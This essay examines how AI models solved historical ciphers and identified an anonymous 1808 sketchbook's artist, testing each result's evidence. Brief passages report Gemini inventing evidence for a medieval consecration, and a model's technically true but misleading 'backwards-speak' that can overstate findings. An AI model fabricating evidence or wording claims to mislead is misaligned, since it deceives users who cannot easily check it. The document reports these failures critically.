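The other 44 readable positions are one to three words off. The model's explanation is hyphenated words, the sign "&", paragraph numbers, and a Greek phrase missing from the transcription. It would be fair to count these one way throughout, but not to choose whichever neighbouring word has the right initial at each position. At least one of the six nearest words will have that initial by chance about 30 percent of the time.

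The reading of the poem is secure even if the model did choose in that way. Picking 44 positions out of 275 takes about 170 bits, and picking one of six neighbours at each takes another 114. The 275 letters have about 825 bits of redundancy, so more than 500 bits remain after subtracting both. Each of the 44 letters is much less certain than the poem as a whole, although the surrounding letters usually leave little doubt about it.

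In the fourth line, the letters spell IRSH where the meaning requires IRISH. The model reported this as either a slip or a deliberate contraction, and noted that "Irsh" gives the line ten syllables. The missing letter does not affect the rest of the poem.

The nine unread letters are in the fifth line, between AND and THIS USURP'D AUTHORITIE:

| Position | 149 | 150 | 151 | 152 | 153 | 154 | 155 | 156 | 157 |
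|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 56 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Letter | C | O | N | E | R | T | H | T | O |

The model tried shifting the pages, dropping letters, assuming misprinted numbers, and searching a dictionary for words that might fit. None of this produced English, so the model left the gap unfilled. By then it had nearly the whole poem and a strong incentive to finish it, so this is good evidence that long persistence does not have to end in a forced solution.

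Its case for the nine letters themselves is weaker. It argued that they must be what the text gives, because eight of the nine numbers lead to a word that is the first on its page with that initial. But eight of the nine numbers are five or lower, and a word so near the top of a page will usually be the first with its initial, whether or not the number is correct.

A less cautious reading came from a human, an anonymous commenter on the blog Schneier on Security (2026), who proposed on 16 September that the letters read CONERTH TO. Conerth would be a spelling of Cornerth or Cornert, which the commenter described as an offshoot of the prominent de Grey family. This reading changes no letters, but the commenter gave no source for the family, and it is hard to see why its name would appear in the sentence. Spelling was so loose in the 1650s that almost any pronounceable string could pass for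 a surname, so the match is weak evidence for the proposal.

The meaning of the gap is easier to guess than its wording. Urquhart wants the king to do something about the usurped authority and reign in its place. Without the C, the letters match OVERTHRO in six of eight places, and "overthrow this usurp'd authority" would suit the poem very well. This is a better guess than Conerth, but it requires dropping one letter, changing two others, and accepting that the final W is missing.

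Urquhart's habit provides a test. If the reading is right, the first word beginning with V on page 151 should be at a position whose number a printer could have misprinted as 4, and the first word beginning with R on page 156 should be at one he could have misprinted as 2. Without such a result, the model's blank is the better reading.

### Checking the solutions against surviving copies

A refutation of the Distich solution appeared almost at once, in a folder on the code-sharing site GitHub dated 1 September. It became more widely known on 9 September, when Schneier's *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026) reported the solution and the first commenter linked to the refutation. The refutation was mistaken. According to kjfriedo's *AI zrejme rozlúštila 373 rokov starú šifru, otvorila však nový bibliografický problém*, a short news item in Slovak, the rule reproduces all 64 letters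 from the 1834 edition. The writer had already brought the Distich to Schmeh's attention in 2014, under the name Hans Jahr.

A second commenter objected that the British Library's copy of the 1653 book does not contain the Distich, quoting a Wikipedia passage that had no source at the time. The model had relied on the 1834 edition. If no early copy contained the cipher, a later editor or printer might have added it, and one commenter raised the possibility of pirated copies with "dodgy additions".

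The British Library copy does lack the Distich. But on 10 September the same Slovak checker wrote on Schneier on Security that a 1653 copy in the National Library of Scotland (shelfmark H.32.a.39) has it. kjfriedo adds that a copy in New Zealand differs from others in its final gathering (group of folded leaves), and that nobody yet knows whether the form with the Distich or the one without it came first.

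This dispute mattered more to the cipher's authorship than to its solution. Even if the Distich had been added later, whoever composed it must have counted through these 32 petitions to spell out this couplet, because the numbers would not otherwise produce it.

The Octastich had a similar history. In 2017 a reader of Schmeh's list could not find it in an online edition of *The Jewel* and asked where it came from. It is on the book's final leaves, which are missing from the copy used for the EEBO-TCP transcription. According to the model's output, its search had found no free images of a 1652 copy, and someone would need to consult a physical copy or the 1983 scholarly edition.

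The Slovak checker obtained scans of a copy in Glasgow (Sp Coll Bi2-l.17), and library staff confirmed that the leaves with the Octastich are an original part of it. The scans gave the same nine letters, CONERTHTO, so an error in the digital transcription cannot explain them. Urquhart may have made a mistake, or the printer may have set some of the numbers wrongly.

The scans also largely confirmed the shift. The page numbers run without a break through these pages, which rules out a missing or duplicated page in that copy. Position 158 gives the expected T on page 158, and positions 159 to 161 give H, I and S if each is moved back a page. The H depends on how one counts a word broken across two lines.

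The model gave two possible explanations for the shift. Either Urquhart used a page twice, or the printer accidentally repeated a 5 at positions 154 and 155. These results weakly favour the first, because a repeated 5 would start the shift by position 156, but position 158 still works without the shift. The evidence is weak because about one English word in six begins with T, so position 158 could work by chance.

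On 7 November David Oranchak, a codebreaker who helped solve one of the Zodiac killer's ciphers in 2020, announced on Schneier on Security that he had made a video on the two ciphers. In it he goes through the steps needed to verify the solutions and concludes that they "do appear to be correct". He had been unable to trace the Distich back further than the 1834 edition, or the Octastich further than the 1983 edition, and asked readers for help, although the shelfmarks of the Scottish and Glasgow copies had been in the same comment thread since September.

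A check of all 285 numbers against a physical copy of *The Jewel* was still pending when the Glasgow results appeared, and nobody seems to have published one since. It would show how many of the 44 inexact positions come from the digital transcription. The full check of the Distich used the 1834 wording, so someone should also count the words in the Scottish copy of 1653.

Anyone who checks the Octastich will need a more complete list of numbers than the one on Schmeh's blog, which has only 272, as Davidsch found in 2019. Comparing its lines with the poem shows that eight numbers are missing from the second line and five from the sixth. With that list, the page rule fails in the second line, and a correct solution looks wrong.

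## A German radio message of 1918 and a Napoleonic letter of 1809

Within days of the Enigma message, two people who were not codebreakers used GPT-6 Astra to decipher two more messages. On 17 September 2026 a developer published the text of a German radio message from 1918, and the next day an AI engineer published an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The radio message was deciphered with a key that codebreakers already had, so the model had no chance to adjust the key to fit the message. For the letter, the model had to work out most of the key itself, and there is much less evidence for some parts of that key than for others.

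### How the ADFGVX cipher works

In the last months of the First World War, German army and diplomatic stations in the Balkans, the Black Sea and the Middle East used a hand cipher called ADFGVX for radio messages. The ciphertext contains only those six letters, which Schmeh explains the Germans chose because they are easy to tell apart in Morse code.

The first stage turns each letter or digit into a pair of letters. The sender writes a keyword into a grid of six rows and six columns, then fills the remaining cells with the rest of the alphabet and the ten digits. With the keyword ZEPHYR, the grid looks like this:

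| | A | D | F | G | V | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Z | E | P | H | Y | R |
| **D** | A | B | C | D | F | G |
| **F** | I | J | K | L | M | N |
| **G** | O | Q | S | T | U | V |
| **V** | W | X | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **X** | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Each pair gives the row and then the column, so S is GF and E is AD. SEND HELP becomes GF AD FX DG AG AD FG AF. If the sender stopped here, a codebreaker could count how often each pair appears and solve the message like any simple substitution cipher.

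The second stage breaks up the pairs. The sender writes the sixteen letters in rows under another keyword, here ROBIN:

| R | O | B | I | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | F | A | D | F |
| X | D | G | A | G |
| A | D | F | G | A |
| F | | | | |

He then copies out the columns in the alphabetical order of their headings (B, I, N, O, R), which gives AGF DAG FGA FDD GXAF. The G and F that together stood for S are now the 13th and 10th letters. A codebreaker can't count the pairs until he has put the columns back in order.

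A wrong letter in the ciphertext spoils only one letter of the plaintext, but a missing letter can put several columns out of place, because the receiver uses the length of the message to calculate where each column starts.

### A keyword from the wrong date

British and American intelligence intercepted hundreds of these messages between July and December 1918 and recovered most of the keys at the time, according to *Deciphering ADFGVX messages from the Eastern Front of World War I* (Lasry, Niebel and colleagues, 2017). The American officer James Rives Childs, who wrote a report on German military ciphers in about December 1918, preserved the intercepts. Lasry and his colleagues used a new computer method to read all but about twenty of them.

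In a 2017 comment under Schmeh's article, Lasry wrote that he thought most of the remaining messages probably used keys he had already found, each in force for three days, but contained errors made in enciphering, sending or intercepting them. He had solved similar messages with missing or superfluous groups of letters by trial and error, but had no success with these.

The developer prinz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* that the model deciphered a German radio message of 27 November 1918. Childs had already described the keyword, TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG ("troop movement"), in a book on German ciphers, so the model did not have to discover the key, but it did have to try it on a message sent 12 days before its recorded introduction on 9 December.

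The sender used the same keyword for both stages. It has 19 letters and the message has 170, so the sender filled eight rows of 19 and one of 18. Every column holds nine letters except the last, under the final G, which holds eight. T comes 16th when the keyword's letters are put in alphabetical order. The fifteen columns before it contain 14 × 9 + 8 = 134 letters, so the T column begins with letter 135 of the message, which is an A. By the same arithmetic, the first R column begins with letter 108, a V. The pair AV stands for E in this keyword's grid, and E is the first letter of the plaintext.

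The message begins EIN ENGLISCHER KREUZER EINLIEG X SEWASTOPOL X S4STEN, where the letter X mostly serves as a full stop. This means that an English cruiser arrived at Sevastopol on a date ending in 4. The rest of the message adds that a squadron of the Allies follows on the 26th.

DeepTech's *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6 Astra用6小时解开* (2026), a Chinese article mainly about the Napoleonic letter, calls this result disputed, because the date of the key does not fit and nobody has independently reproduced the decryption. The date is a puzzle, but a weak objection to the reading. The plaintext has 85 letters and digits, exactly half the 170 letters of the ciphertext, so the model did not add or drop anything to make the key work. If each key lasted three days, there would be about sixty keys for July to December, and choosing among them gives about six bits of freedom. At the 3.1 bits per character that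 codebreakers use for army German, the 85 characters have roughly 264 bits of redundancy. Even a solver who could choose any grid and any order of 19 columns would have only about 195 bits of freedom.

The second objection is fair but would be easy to address. The ciphertext and keyword are both public, so anyone can repeat the arithmetic by hand in an hour or two.

The model's explanation for the earlier failures was that the November message used a key recorded as taking effect in December. A solver who tried only the keys known to be in force in late November would have missed it, even with a good copy of the message. Why the message used this key is unknown. Distant stations must have received their keys in advance, so an operator might have picked the wrong one from his list. The recorded starting date could also be wrong.

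### The cruiser at Sevastopol

The German is garbled in two places. EINLIEG should presumably be EINLIEF, "came into port", and the first digit of S4STEN is lost. The model left both unchanged and gave the date in English as "?4th". It then searched for the ships and found the log of the British cruiser HMS Canterbury, which reached Sevastopol on 24 November 1918. The log also records an Allied squadron arriving on the 26th.

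This is good evidence that the message was accurate. It adds little to the case for the key, which was already overwhelming, and the match is a bit looser than it looks. The 26 is in the deciphered text, so its agreement with the log is independent. But the 2 of 24 is missing, and anyone who restores it from the log can count only the 4 as a match, which would also fit the 4th or the 14th. The message doesn't name the cruiser either. Canterbury is the obvious candidate, but to be sure, a historian would have to check that no other British cruiser came in that day.

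Tech Times' *GPT-6 Astra Cracks a 108-Year-Old WW1 Cipher* (2026) reports that the message went to the German High Command and was apparently meant for a naval commander or an admiral. The 85 characters include no addressee, so these details would have to come from another source, such as a heading on the intercept.

Tech Times also gives the transmission date as 29 November, two days later than prinz does. On either date, the sender was announcing that a squadron "follows" on a day already past. Perhaps the sender wrote the message on the 24th or 25th and it went out late. In any case, the news belongs to late November, so the intercept is unlikely to be a misdated December message.

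### The letter to General Marmont

In March 1809 Auguste de Marmont commanded about 13,000 French troops in Dalmatia, across the Adriatic from Italy. Austria was about to go to war with France, and its territory lay between Marmont and every other French army. On 16 March Napoleon ordered his stepson Eugène de Beauharnais, the viceroy of Italy, to tell Marmont where all the French and allied forces stood. Eugène was to write in cipher and send the letter with "un officier intelligent" (an intelligent officer).

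The AI engineer Carter Church (2026), in *Breaking the Marmont Cipher, 1809*, identifies a surviving letter as that one, or as one written to exactly that order. Its first line is in plain French and mentions earlier letters of the 8th, 14th and 20th of the month. It is followed by 24 rows of numbers, stray letters and invented symbols. The key is lost. The whole ciphertext was available only as a plate in a 1969 French army journal, where it is misdated. On the digitised plate, each sign is about nineteen pixels across.

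Church had never broken a cipher. He saw a post by Carter Leffen (Weierud spells the name Leffer) about the Enigma message, and looked for a problem of his own in the list of unsolved ciphers kept by Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer.

The letter uses a homophonic cipher, in which each common letter of the alphabet has several signs. E might be 12 in one word, 47 in the next and a small cross in a third, so that no sign is conspicuously frequent. Church counts 1,300 units of cipher and 155 different signs, of which 29 stand for whole words, such as *de*, *vous* and *général*.

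The model first cut the plate into rows and gave every different-looking mark its own label, which produced 1,320 units and 175 labels. It then merged the labels of marks it judged to be the same sign in different handwriting. It took 33 letter values from a partial table by Daniel Tant, a French historian of cryptology, and these account for 435 units, a third of the letter. Row 14 also contained one word in ordinary letters, CONSEQUENT, which the model could use.

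For the remaining signs, the model wrote a program that used simulated annealing. Like the hillclimbing used on Enigma messages, this method improves a trial key step by step, but early on it also accepts some changes that make the key worse, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre answer. The program scored the resulting French against sequences of three, four and five letters in works by Hugo and Dumas and in Marmont's memoirs. When a sign kept spoiling otherwise good French, the model tested whether it stood for a whole word.

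The result is a prewar military briefing. It places about 40,000 Bavarians around Munich and Passau, some 30,000 Poles near the Vistula threatening Kraków, and the Saxons near Dresden, before covering the French corps. DeepTech notes that the forces and their numbers follow Napoleon's order of 16 March almost item by item. Church uses these details to date the letter to late March 1809, about two weeks before Austria attacked.

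Live Science's *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'* reports that Church gave the model one prompt and one image and had the answer six hours later. This slightly overstates the achievement, because Tant's table supplied a third of the text and the six hours were only the model's running time. Church then spent several evenings checking the history and preparing files so that others could repeat the work. He asked Tomokiyo to verify the solution. According to Church, Tomokiyo did so, marked the letter as solved and corrected the date on his list from 1807 to 1809.

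### Signs that occur only once

Church told Live Science there was "essentially zero chance" that an incorrect key could give coherent and historically consistent output. For the letter as a whole, he is right. If each of the 122 signs missing from Tant's table could have stood for any letter or any of a thousand words, choosing their meanings would take about ten bits per sign, or 1,220 bits in total. Deciding which marks to merge might add another 300. But 1,300 units of French have something like 3,900 bits of redundancy, which exceeds that total by well over 2,000 bits.

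The use of Marmont's memoirs was a possible weakness, because a program that favours text resembling them will lean towards sentences about generals and armies. The result will then look historically consistent partly because of that bias. Church had the solver run again without the memoirs and other texts of the Napoleonic period, and it recovered the same main content.

The surplus of evidence is uneven, though. An "incorrect key" might differ from the true one in only a single rare sign, and its output would then be almost identical and just as coherent.

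Before accepting a value, the model checked against the plate that it improved the French at every place where the sign occurred. This is a good test for a sign that occurs seven times, which is about the average for those the model had to work out. The model can guess a letter from the first occurrence and test it on the other six. If a wrong letter fits a given place about one time in nine, it will pass all six tests about once in half a million tries. A sign that occurs once can only be checked at the place the guess came from, so the guess always passes.

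Some of these guesses are still very safe. If the single unknown sign is in MUNI?H, it is a C. But if it stands for a whole word, as in "General ? is marching on Dresden", then Davout, Masséna and Oudinot all fit the French grammar, and the solver can choose only by knowing where each general was. The chosen name may well be correct, but it is not evidence of where that general was, because the solver used that knowledge to choose it.

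Confirmation has to come from outside the text. Cryptiana's *Reconstruction of a Cipher used by Charles de Danzay* (2026), a post by Tomokiyo, gives an example. A 1574 letter from the French ambassador to Denmark included a cipher passage that may have been too short to solve by analysis. Sergey Ryabov found a 1578 letter from the ambassador with the decipherment written in the margin and used it to reconstruct the cipher. A second letter to Marmont in the same cipher would provide similar confirmation for the rare signs in the 1809 letter.

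Napoleon's order can serve as a substitute check for some of the signs. If the order and the letter name the same general at the same point, the match supports the value the model assigned to the sign for his name, provided the model chose that value without consulting the order.

The order cannot be used to check the most quotable phrase in the deciphered letter, *quelques troupes ou un rassemblement de canailles* ("a few troops or a gathering of rabble"). In the corresponding passage of the order, Napoleon says that Marmont should not let himself be frightened by a handful of something, but the editors of the 1865 edition of his correspondence replaced the word with dots. AI has not necessarily restored the censored word because, as DeepTech rightly points out, Eugène's headquarters based the letter on the order but did not copy it out. The phrase shows what Marmont was told, and Napoleon's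 own word may have been different.

Church does not present all of his result as settled. He calls it "a full working reading", and his post has a section headed "The soft spots". He has also released his transcription, his list of signs and a script that regenerates the text, so anyone can count how often each sign occurs and mark those that occur only once. His caution is easily lost when others retell the result. DeepTech is careful about the *canailles* in its summary, but it gives the generals and troop numbers without indicating which signs are well tested.

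### Daniel Bourdeau's collection

Three days before Church published, another solver, Daniel Bourdeau, had given up on the same letter. By then he had read or partly read more than thirty ciphers from lists like Tomokiyo's in a few weeks, and Church thinks he was using AI models too. Tomokiyo's site now advises solvers to check their work against Bourdeau's.

In his notes on the Marmont letter, Bourdeau wrote "There is nothing to work on" and explained that the ciphertext "is not published anywhere I can reach". The explanation is a fair report of a failed search, but the first statement goes too far, since the plate was online in the French academic archive Persée all along. This mistake is the opposite of forcing a solution, and it was easy to correct because Bourdeau had recorded his reason, which let Church see that the missing piece was an image.

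The collection records at least one failure and includes partial as well as complete readings. Jaff reported less than that about the months of failed attempts before the Urquhart solution. But one documented failure does not show that Bourdeau logs every attempt, and without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate a success rate from the thirty readings. "Partly read" is also vague. For each cipher, a reader would want to know which signs recur often enough to test and which ones Bourdeau filled in from context.

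### How codebreakers have reacted

Tomokiyo wrote on his site that 2026 "will be remembered as a turning point" for historical codebreaking. He told the AFP news agency that by mid-October people using AI had cracked most of the ciphers on his list, nearly all of them within a month. In The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), which carries the AFP report, he says he is excited to see old problems solved but uneasy that AI "seems to have solved these difficult problems so easily". A fellow codebreaker told him, "I feel useless."

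Weierud was most astonished that the model had broken the Enigma message without guidance. Schneier, a professional cryptographer, was more matter-of-fact about the Urquhart ciphers and described AI as good at work that involves a lot of searching and testing.

Church's view is close to Schneier's. "What AI mostly brings is persistence," he told AFP. He thinks a patient expert could have read the Marmont letter decades ago, but few people would spend weeks on a poor scan from a military history journal when historians have more important problems. Neither of his two starting files was secret, and the method was old. The same is true of the 1918 message, where the keyword was in print and the missing step was to try it on the wrong date.

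Church also said that he needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. This makes it easier for people without that knowledge to work on ciphers, but it leaves the few people who have it to judge the solutions, and dozens are arriving at once. Tomokiyo expects some hard ciphers to remain unsolved for years because there is less related material to help a model with them. That shortage will also leave him with less to check a proposed solution against.

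## Who built the Florence Baptistery, and who drew an unsigned sketchbook

Anyone who doubts an Enigma key can run it again, but no such test can show who was behind a medieval building or who drew a picture. Those answers are only as reliable as the documents that support them. In 2025, the chatbots that historian Elon Danziger tried never reached his answer about who was behind the Florence Baptistery. A year later, an AI model took 22 minutes to give historian Mark Humphries a name for the artist of an unsigned sketchbook, and it pointed him to a diary that could prove the name wrong.

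### Three chatbots and the baptistery

The Baptistery of San Giovanni stands opposite Florence's cathedral. Historians long assumed that Pope Nicholas II, who was also bishop of Florence, consecrated it in 1059. The art historian Danziger spent years studying the building's origins, and in 2024 published an account in which Pope Gregory VII led the project after his election in 1073.

Newser's *Why AI Couldn't Crack an 11th-Century Italian Mystery* (2025) summarizes Danziger's clues. Florence in the 11th century was arguably too poor for such a sophisticated building. The design draws heavily on the Pantheon in Rome, by then a papal church. Florentines had lost confidence in a corrupt bishop and were turning away from baptism in their own city, which presumably gave a pope a reason to intervene. Danziger considers Gregory the only plausible driving force once Nicholas II is ruled out.

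In *I Asked ChatGPT to Solve an 800-Year-Old Italian Mystery*, Danziger (2025) describes taking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through different parts of this investigation to see whether they would spot the same clues, recognise their importance and reach the same conclusion. The models could pull relevant information out of dense texts, but they "couldn't piece together a wholly new idea".

Danziger asked the models which texts they planned to rely on. None named the 2006 book by Guido Tigler that had changed his own thinking, which argues for a later date. He also prodded them to examine the consecration of 1059, for which no direct record exists. ChatGPT and Claude noted the missing record but drew no conclusions from it. Gemini invented evidence that the consecration had taken place.

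Gemini's answer is a clear overreach, and it did not come from a long search. Danziger could catch it because he already knew that there was no record. Waddington, who caught ChatGPT's errors about *Der Giftpilz* in the same way, writes that such failures "are visible only to the people who least need the tool".

The other shortcomings are harder to score, because Danziger measured the chatbots against his own conclusion. He reached that conclusion partly by elimination, which works only if the list of possible patrons is complete. The missing record weakens the case for 1059, but Nicholas may still have consecrated the building, since many 11th-century documents have not survived. A chatbot that kept to the traditional date gave a conventional answer that nobody can yet prove false.

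Danziger argues that language models are good at summarising mainstream thinking and therefore tend to ignore "eccentric or contrarian ideas". This may well be why they missed Tigler, whose dating is not widely accepted. But the chatbots may have had no access to the full text of his specialist book from 2006, in which case the unpopularity of his dating would hardly matter. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

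Danziger also ran his test on chatbots of 2025, which stopped early even when he pointed them at the weak spot. This is the opposite of the determination Breen described nine months later. Repeating the test on newer models would not tell us much, because Danziger has since described his thesis in The New York Times, and a model that can search the web might find it there. A fairer test would need a question whose answer is not online.

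### An artist on the fur-trade route

In 2022, Humphries, a professor of history at Wilfrid Laurier University in Ontario, found a catalogue entry for an anonymous sketchbook in Yale's Beinecke Library. The sketchbook records a journey in 1808 from Montreal to Fort William, a fur-trading post on Lake Superior, and back. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, Humphries (2026) says he had spent many hours trying to identify the artist.

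The book has 84 pages, 34 of them with drawings or watercolours. The artist captioned most of the pictures but dated only three. The first shows the coast of Newfoundland from a passing ship in March 1808. Later ones show people and places in what is now Quebec, as well as the Chaudière Falls at modern Ottawa on 8 June and the fort at St. Joseph's on Lake Huron. The captions are short, but the handwriting is distinctive. Capital letters stretch forward under the line, and the long tails of the d's curl back around the word.

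In late October 2026, while testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, Humphries gave it the sketchbook, expecting the task to be impossible. He describes his prompting as minimal. According to Geekweek's *Tajemnica sprzed 200 lat rozwiązana w 22 minuty. AI zidentyfikowała autora szkicownika* (2026), a Polish news report, he directed the model to the digitised pages and asked it to find sources.

Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the search. The model's candidate was Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, Viscount of Chabot (1780–1875), a French aristocrat who had served in the British army and spent part of 1808 in Canada. His name came up in the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader, who wrote in his entry for 6 June 1808 that Chabot had left for the interior with William McGillivray and William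 McKay.

This only just fits the picture of the Chaudière Falls on 8 June. The falls are nearly 200 kilometres upriver from Montreal, so a canoe that left on the 6th must have travelled fast. A light canoe carrying important passengers might have managed it, but a freight canoe would have been too slow.

At this point Chabot was only a good candidate. The model then found that a footnote in Juliette Reboul's 2014 doctoral thesis on refugees from the French Revolution mentioned a diary of Chabot's journey. The diary was on microfilm in a collection of Lafayette papers, with copies at Cleveland State University. The model had not read the diary, but predicted that reading it would prove the identification.

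Humphries ordered copies and examined them himself. The dates and places in the diary's roughly 162 handwritten pages match those in the sketchbook, and the handwriting looked the same to him. In his entry for 18 June 1808, the day he reached Fort St. Joseph, Chabot wrote "I made a sketch" and described the view of the fort that appears in the sketchbook. That date also makes the early pace more believable, since Chabot would have covered over 700 kilometres in the ten days after the falls.

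The diary was a valuable find in itself. It describes life in Canada in detail, and the papers with it include letters and commercial records about the North West Company, the fur-trading firm that ran Fort William.

### Predicting what an unread diary would show

The model named Chabot before Humphries found the passage about the sketch. That makes the passage stronger evidence than if Humphries had come across it by chance and worked back to Chabot.

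Humphries told Business Insider that the documents the model consulted contain hundreds of names, according to 凤凰网's *历史学家用AI查明200年匿名素描本作者，称AI仍有局限、自己对它很矛盾* (2026). Suppose that two hundred of these people left diaries, and that a wrong person's diary has a one-in-twenty chance of containing something that seems to fit, such as a stop at the right fort in the right month and a mention of drawing. A researcher who reads all two hundred should expect about ten false matches. If the researcher instead picks one person beforehand and reads only that diary, a wrong choice has a one-in-twenty chance of producing a false match.

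A prediction also limits how far anyone can adjust the story to fit the source. Someone who starts from a 162-page diary can find plenty of matches and explain away the mismatches. If a date is wrong, the artist may have misremembered it, and if a place is missing, the diarist may have left it out as unimportant. But the model named Chabot without information about the diary's contents, so it could not have chosen him to fit the entries. The entries therefore test the identification much as the letters outside the crib test an Enigma key.

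The model's prediction was fairly general, though. It was that the diary would confirm Chabot as the artist, and Humphries had to decide what counted as confirmation. A prediction that the diary would place Chabot at the Chaudière Falls on 8 June would have left less room for judgement. The three dated pictures allow tests of that kind, because the artist fixed those dates in 1808 and neither the model nor Humphries could change them. The diary could easily have put Chabot in Quebec City on one of those days, and the identification would then have failed.

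Humphries gave the same task to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2. It named Chabot as the probable artist after about 35 minutes but did not find the diary. Both models were right, but a historian with only Fable's answer would have had a plausible aristocrat and no obvious way to check that he was the artist. Their agreement adds little evidence, since both models may well have relied on the same entry in Frobisher's diary.

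A pointer to a document is one of the safer things to take from a model, because a historian can check whether the document exists and contains what the model predicted. Waddington also reports that a model led her to Japanese foreign ministry records she had not known existed. But a link that ChatGPT described to her as a scholarly resource on *Der Giftpilz* opened a neo-Nazi edition of the book.

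### Other people who could have drawn it

Thousands of people travelled this route in the early 19th century, as Radar Digital notes, but details in the sketchbook rule out nearly all of them. The first picture suggests the artist arrived by sea in the spring of 1808, which counts against anyone who had spent the winter in Canada. The picture of the falls means the artist must have left Montreal in late May or the first days of June.

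Chabot's travelling companions are harder to exclude. If McGillivray and McKay stayed with him, they passed the same falls and reached the same fort on the same days, as did any clerk or servant in the party. Even an exact match of dates and places can't show which of them drew the sketches.

"I made a sketch" is much better evidence, because Chabot reports drawing and identifies the view. It still doesn't quite prove that the sketchbook is Chabot's, since two travellers could have drawn the same fort from the same spot, or someone could have copied Chabot's drawings into another book later, as people often did before photography.

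The handwriting bears on both possibilities. Humphries compared the captions with the diary, and the handwriting looked identical to him, but Geekweek reports that he does not claim to be a handwriting expert. The curling d's make the comparison easier for an amateur, but the captions are short, and Humphries already knew which answer he was looking for.

A specialist could repeat the comparison without that knowledge. Humphries could supply the captions, a page of Chabot's diary, and letters by McGillivray, McKay and a few other educated men of the period, all with the names removed, and ask which sample matches the captions. If the specialist picked Chabot's, very little doubt would remain. Even without this test, Chabot is very probably the artist, because any other candidate would have to share his route, his dates, his view of the fort and apparently his handwriting.

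By late November a Yale librarian had welcomed the finding, but 凤凰网 reports that the university had not acted on it. The librarian's welcome does not show that anyone at Yale had assessed the evidence. Two people who had been working on the same question provided much better support.

### The curators who had already found him

After Humphries published his account, Abe Zettek, curator of Fort William Historical Park in Ontario, wrote to him. Two years earlier, Zettek and his colleague Shawn Patterson had identified Chabot as the artist while preparing a museum exhibition. Zettek later found the diary as well. Humphries explains in his follow-up that their findings were not online because the exhibition could only be seen in person and they had not yet published anything.

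Humphries had unknowingly helped start their investigation. In January 2023 he sent Parks Canada, the national parks agency, a copy of the drawing of Fort St. Joseph, thinking its labelled buildings would interest the staff. A historian at the fort forwarded it that winter. Humphries heard nothing more and assumed the drawing had not been important.

The curators' result is a valuable check because they reached it without knowing of the model's work, and the model could not have copied their answer, which was not online. The curators also had nothing to gain from confirming an AI's discovery. The two results are not completely independent, since both rest on Chabot's diary and perhaps on other shared documents. If an archivist had put the wrong man's name on that diary, the curators and the model would have made the same mistake. But their agreement makes it very unlikely that the model misread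 the evidence and happened to find a diary that fit its error.

It also corrects some earlier claims about the model. In his first account, Humphries wrote that "it would be unlikely that a human could replicate what it did". *GPT 6.2 Astra risolve un mistero storico in 20 minuti*, an Italian report in Punto Informatico, adds that the method struck him because no human colleague would have taken that route. Two people had taken a route that he now calls "remarkably similar", and finished before the model did.

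Humphries had already softened the claim before he published the follow-up. He told Business Insider that a person could do the same investigation, but would have to check hundreds of names and would probably not want to spend years on it. Zettek and Patterson seem to have needed less than two years, if they began when the drawing reached them in 2023. That is still far longer than 22 minutes, and speed is the main point of Humphries's follow-up. He also wrote it to make sure the curators got credit.

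The model's answer holds up, but people exaggerated the problem it solved. According to the headline of *ChatGPT-6.2 Astra solves a historical sketchbook puzzle* (Nield, 2026), experts called the puzzle "almost impossible". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, praised the model for solving a major historical mystery. Radar Digital wrote that the mystery had gone unsolved for more than two centuries. But very few people had ever had the chance to look for the artist, because the sketchbook was in private hands for decades until Yale bought it in 2020, and it was still not online at the end of 2022.

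Punto Informatico reports that Humphries also asked the model several open questions besides the one about the sketchbook, on sources from the Canadian fur trade, and that it often replied with cautious hypotheses. The sketchbook is therefore a success selected from several attempts, and it is weak evidence of how often the model can solve such problems. The cautious replies are also some evidence against overreach, because the model evidently did not present every answer as a discovery.

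### Strange prose and incomplete evidence

Humphries noticed that GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes writes in what he calls "backwards-speak". Its answers can read like riddles that seem wrong at first but turn out to be technically correct. He compares them to a legal disclaimer written in a friendly, colloquial tone. He thinks this happens when the model has to report a result based on incomplete evidence or respond to a task it cannot complete.

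He says his intuition is that the cause is training aimed at tasks like mathematical proofs, where answers are either right or wrong. He adds that such prose would be a warning sign in mathematics, but that evidence in fields like history is often incomplete. If he is right, the odd style might be a sign that the model is unsure. But it would not help much to separate weak answers from sound ones, since a well-supported attribution also rests on incomplete evidence.

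A technically correct sentence can still lead to overreach if the reader takes it for a stronger claim. In an invented example, a model might write, "No source consulted describes another member of Chabot's party drawing the fort." A hurried reader could conclude that the companions are ruled out. But the sentence would also be true if the sources never mentioned what the companions did at the fort. A plainer version would be, "I found nothing about whether the others drew."

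Humphries says that the underlying work is "always sound", however strange the wording. He has good grounds for this in some tasks. For example, he had the model correct an 8,002-row transcription of an 18th-century merchant's daybook against 353 images. The quantities, prices and totals have to agree, so the arithmetic exposes most copying errors. But he wouldn't expect the prose to turn strange in a task like that. Where the evidence is incomplete, there are usually no figures to check the answer against, so it is much harder to know that the work is sound.

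Despite the excitement about his discovery, he told Business Insider that the technology has limits and that he does not use AI to write. He spent about three full days writing up what the model had found in 22 minutes and, according to Punto Informatico, does not think the models are ready for high-level historical interpretation. Danziger's question about the baptistery calls for that kind of interpretation. Identifying the sketchbook's artist required one name and a document to confirm it, so the model's success there does not show that a 2026 model would have done better with Gregory VII.

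Finding Reboul's footnote weakens the idea that models can only find well-known material, because the footnote was about as obscure as an online source can be. But it was not controversial, whereas Tigler's book disputed an accepted date. A model could become very good at finding neglected facts and still give too little weight to unpopular arguments.

### Newton's French source

Zettek and Patterson's unpublished result is a warning for anyone who uses a model to find something new. Breen, for example, traced a Latin passage by Isaac Newton to a French alchemical text. He needs one kind of evidence to show that Newton used the text, and another to show that nobody had noticed this before.

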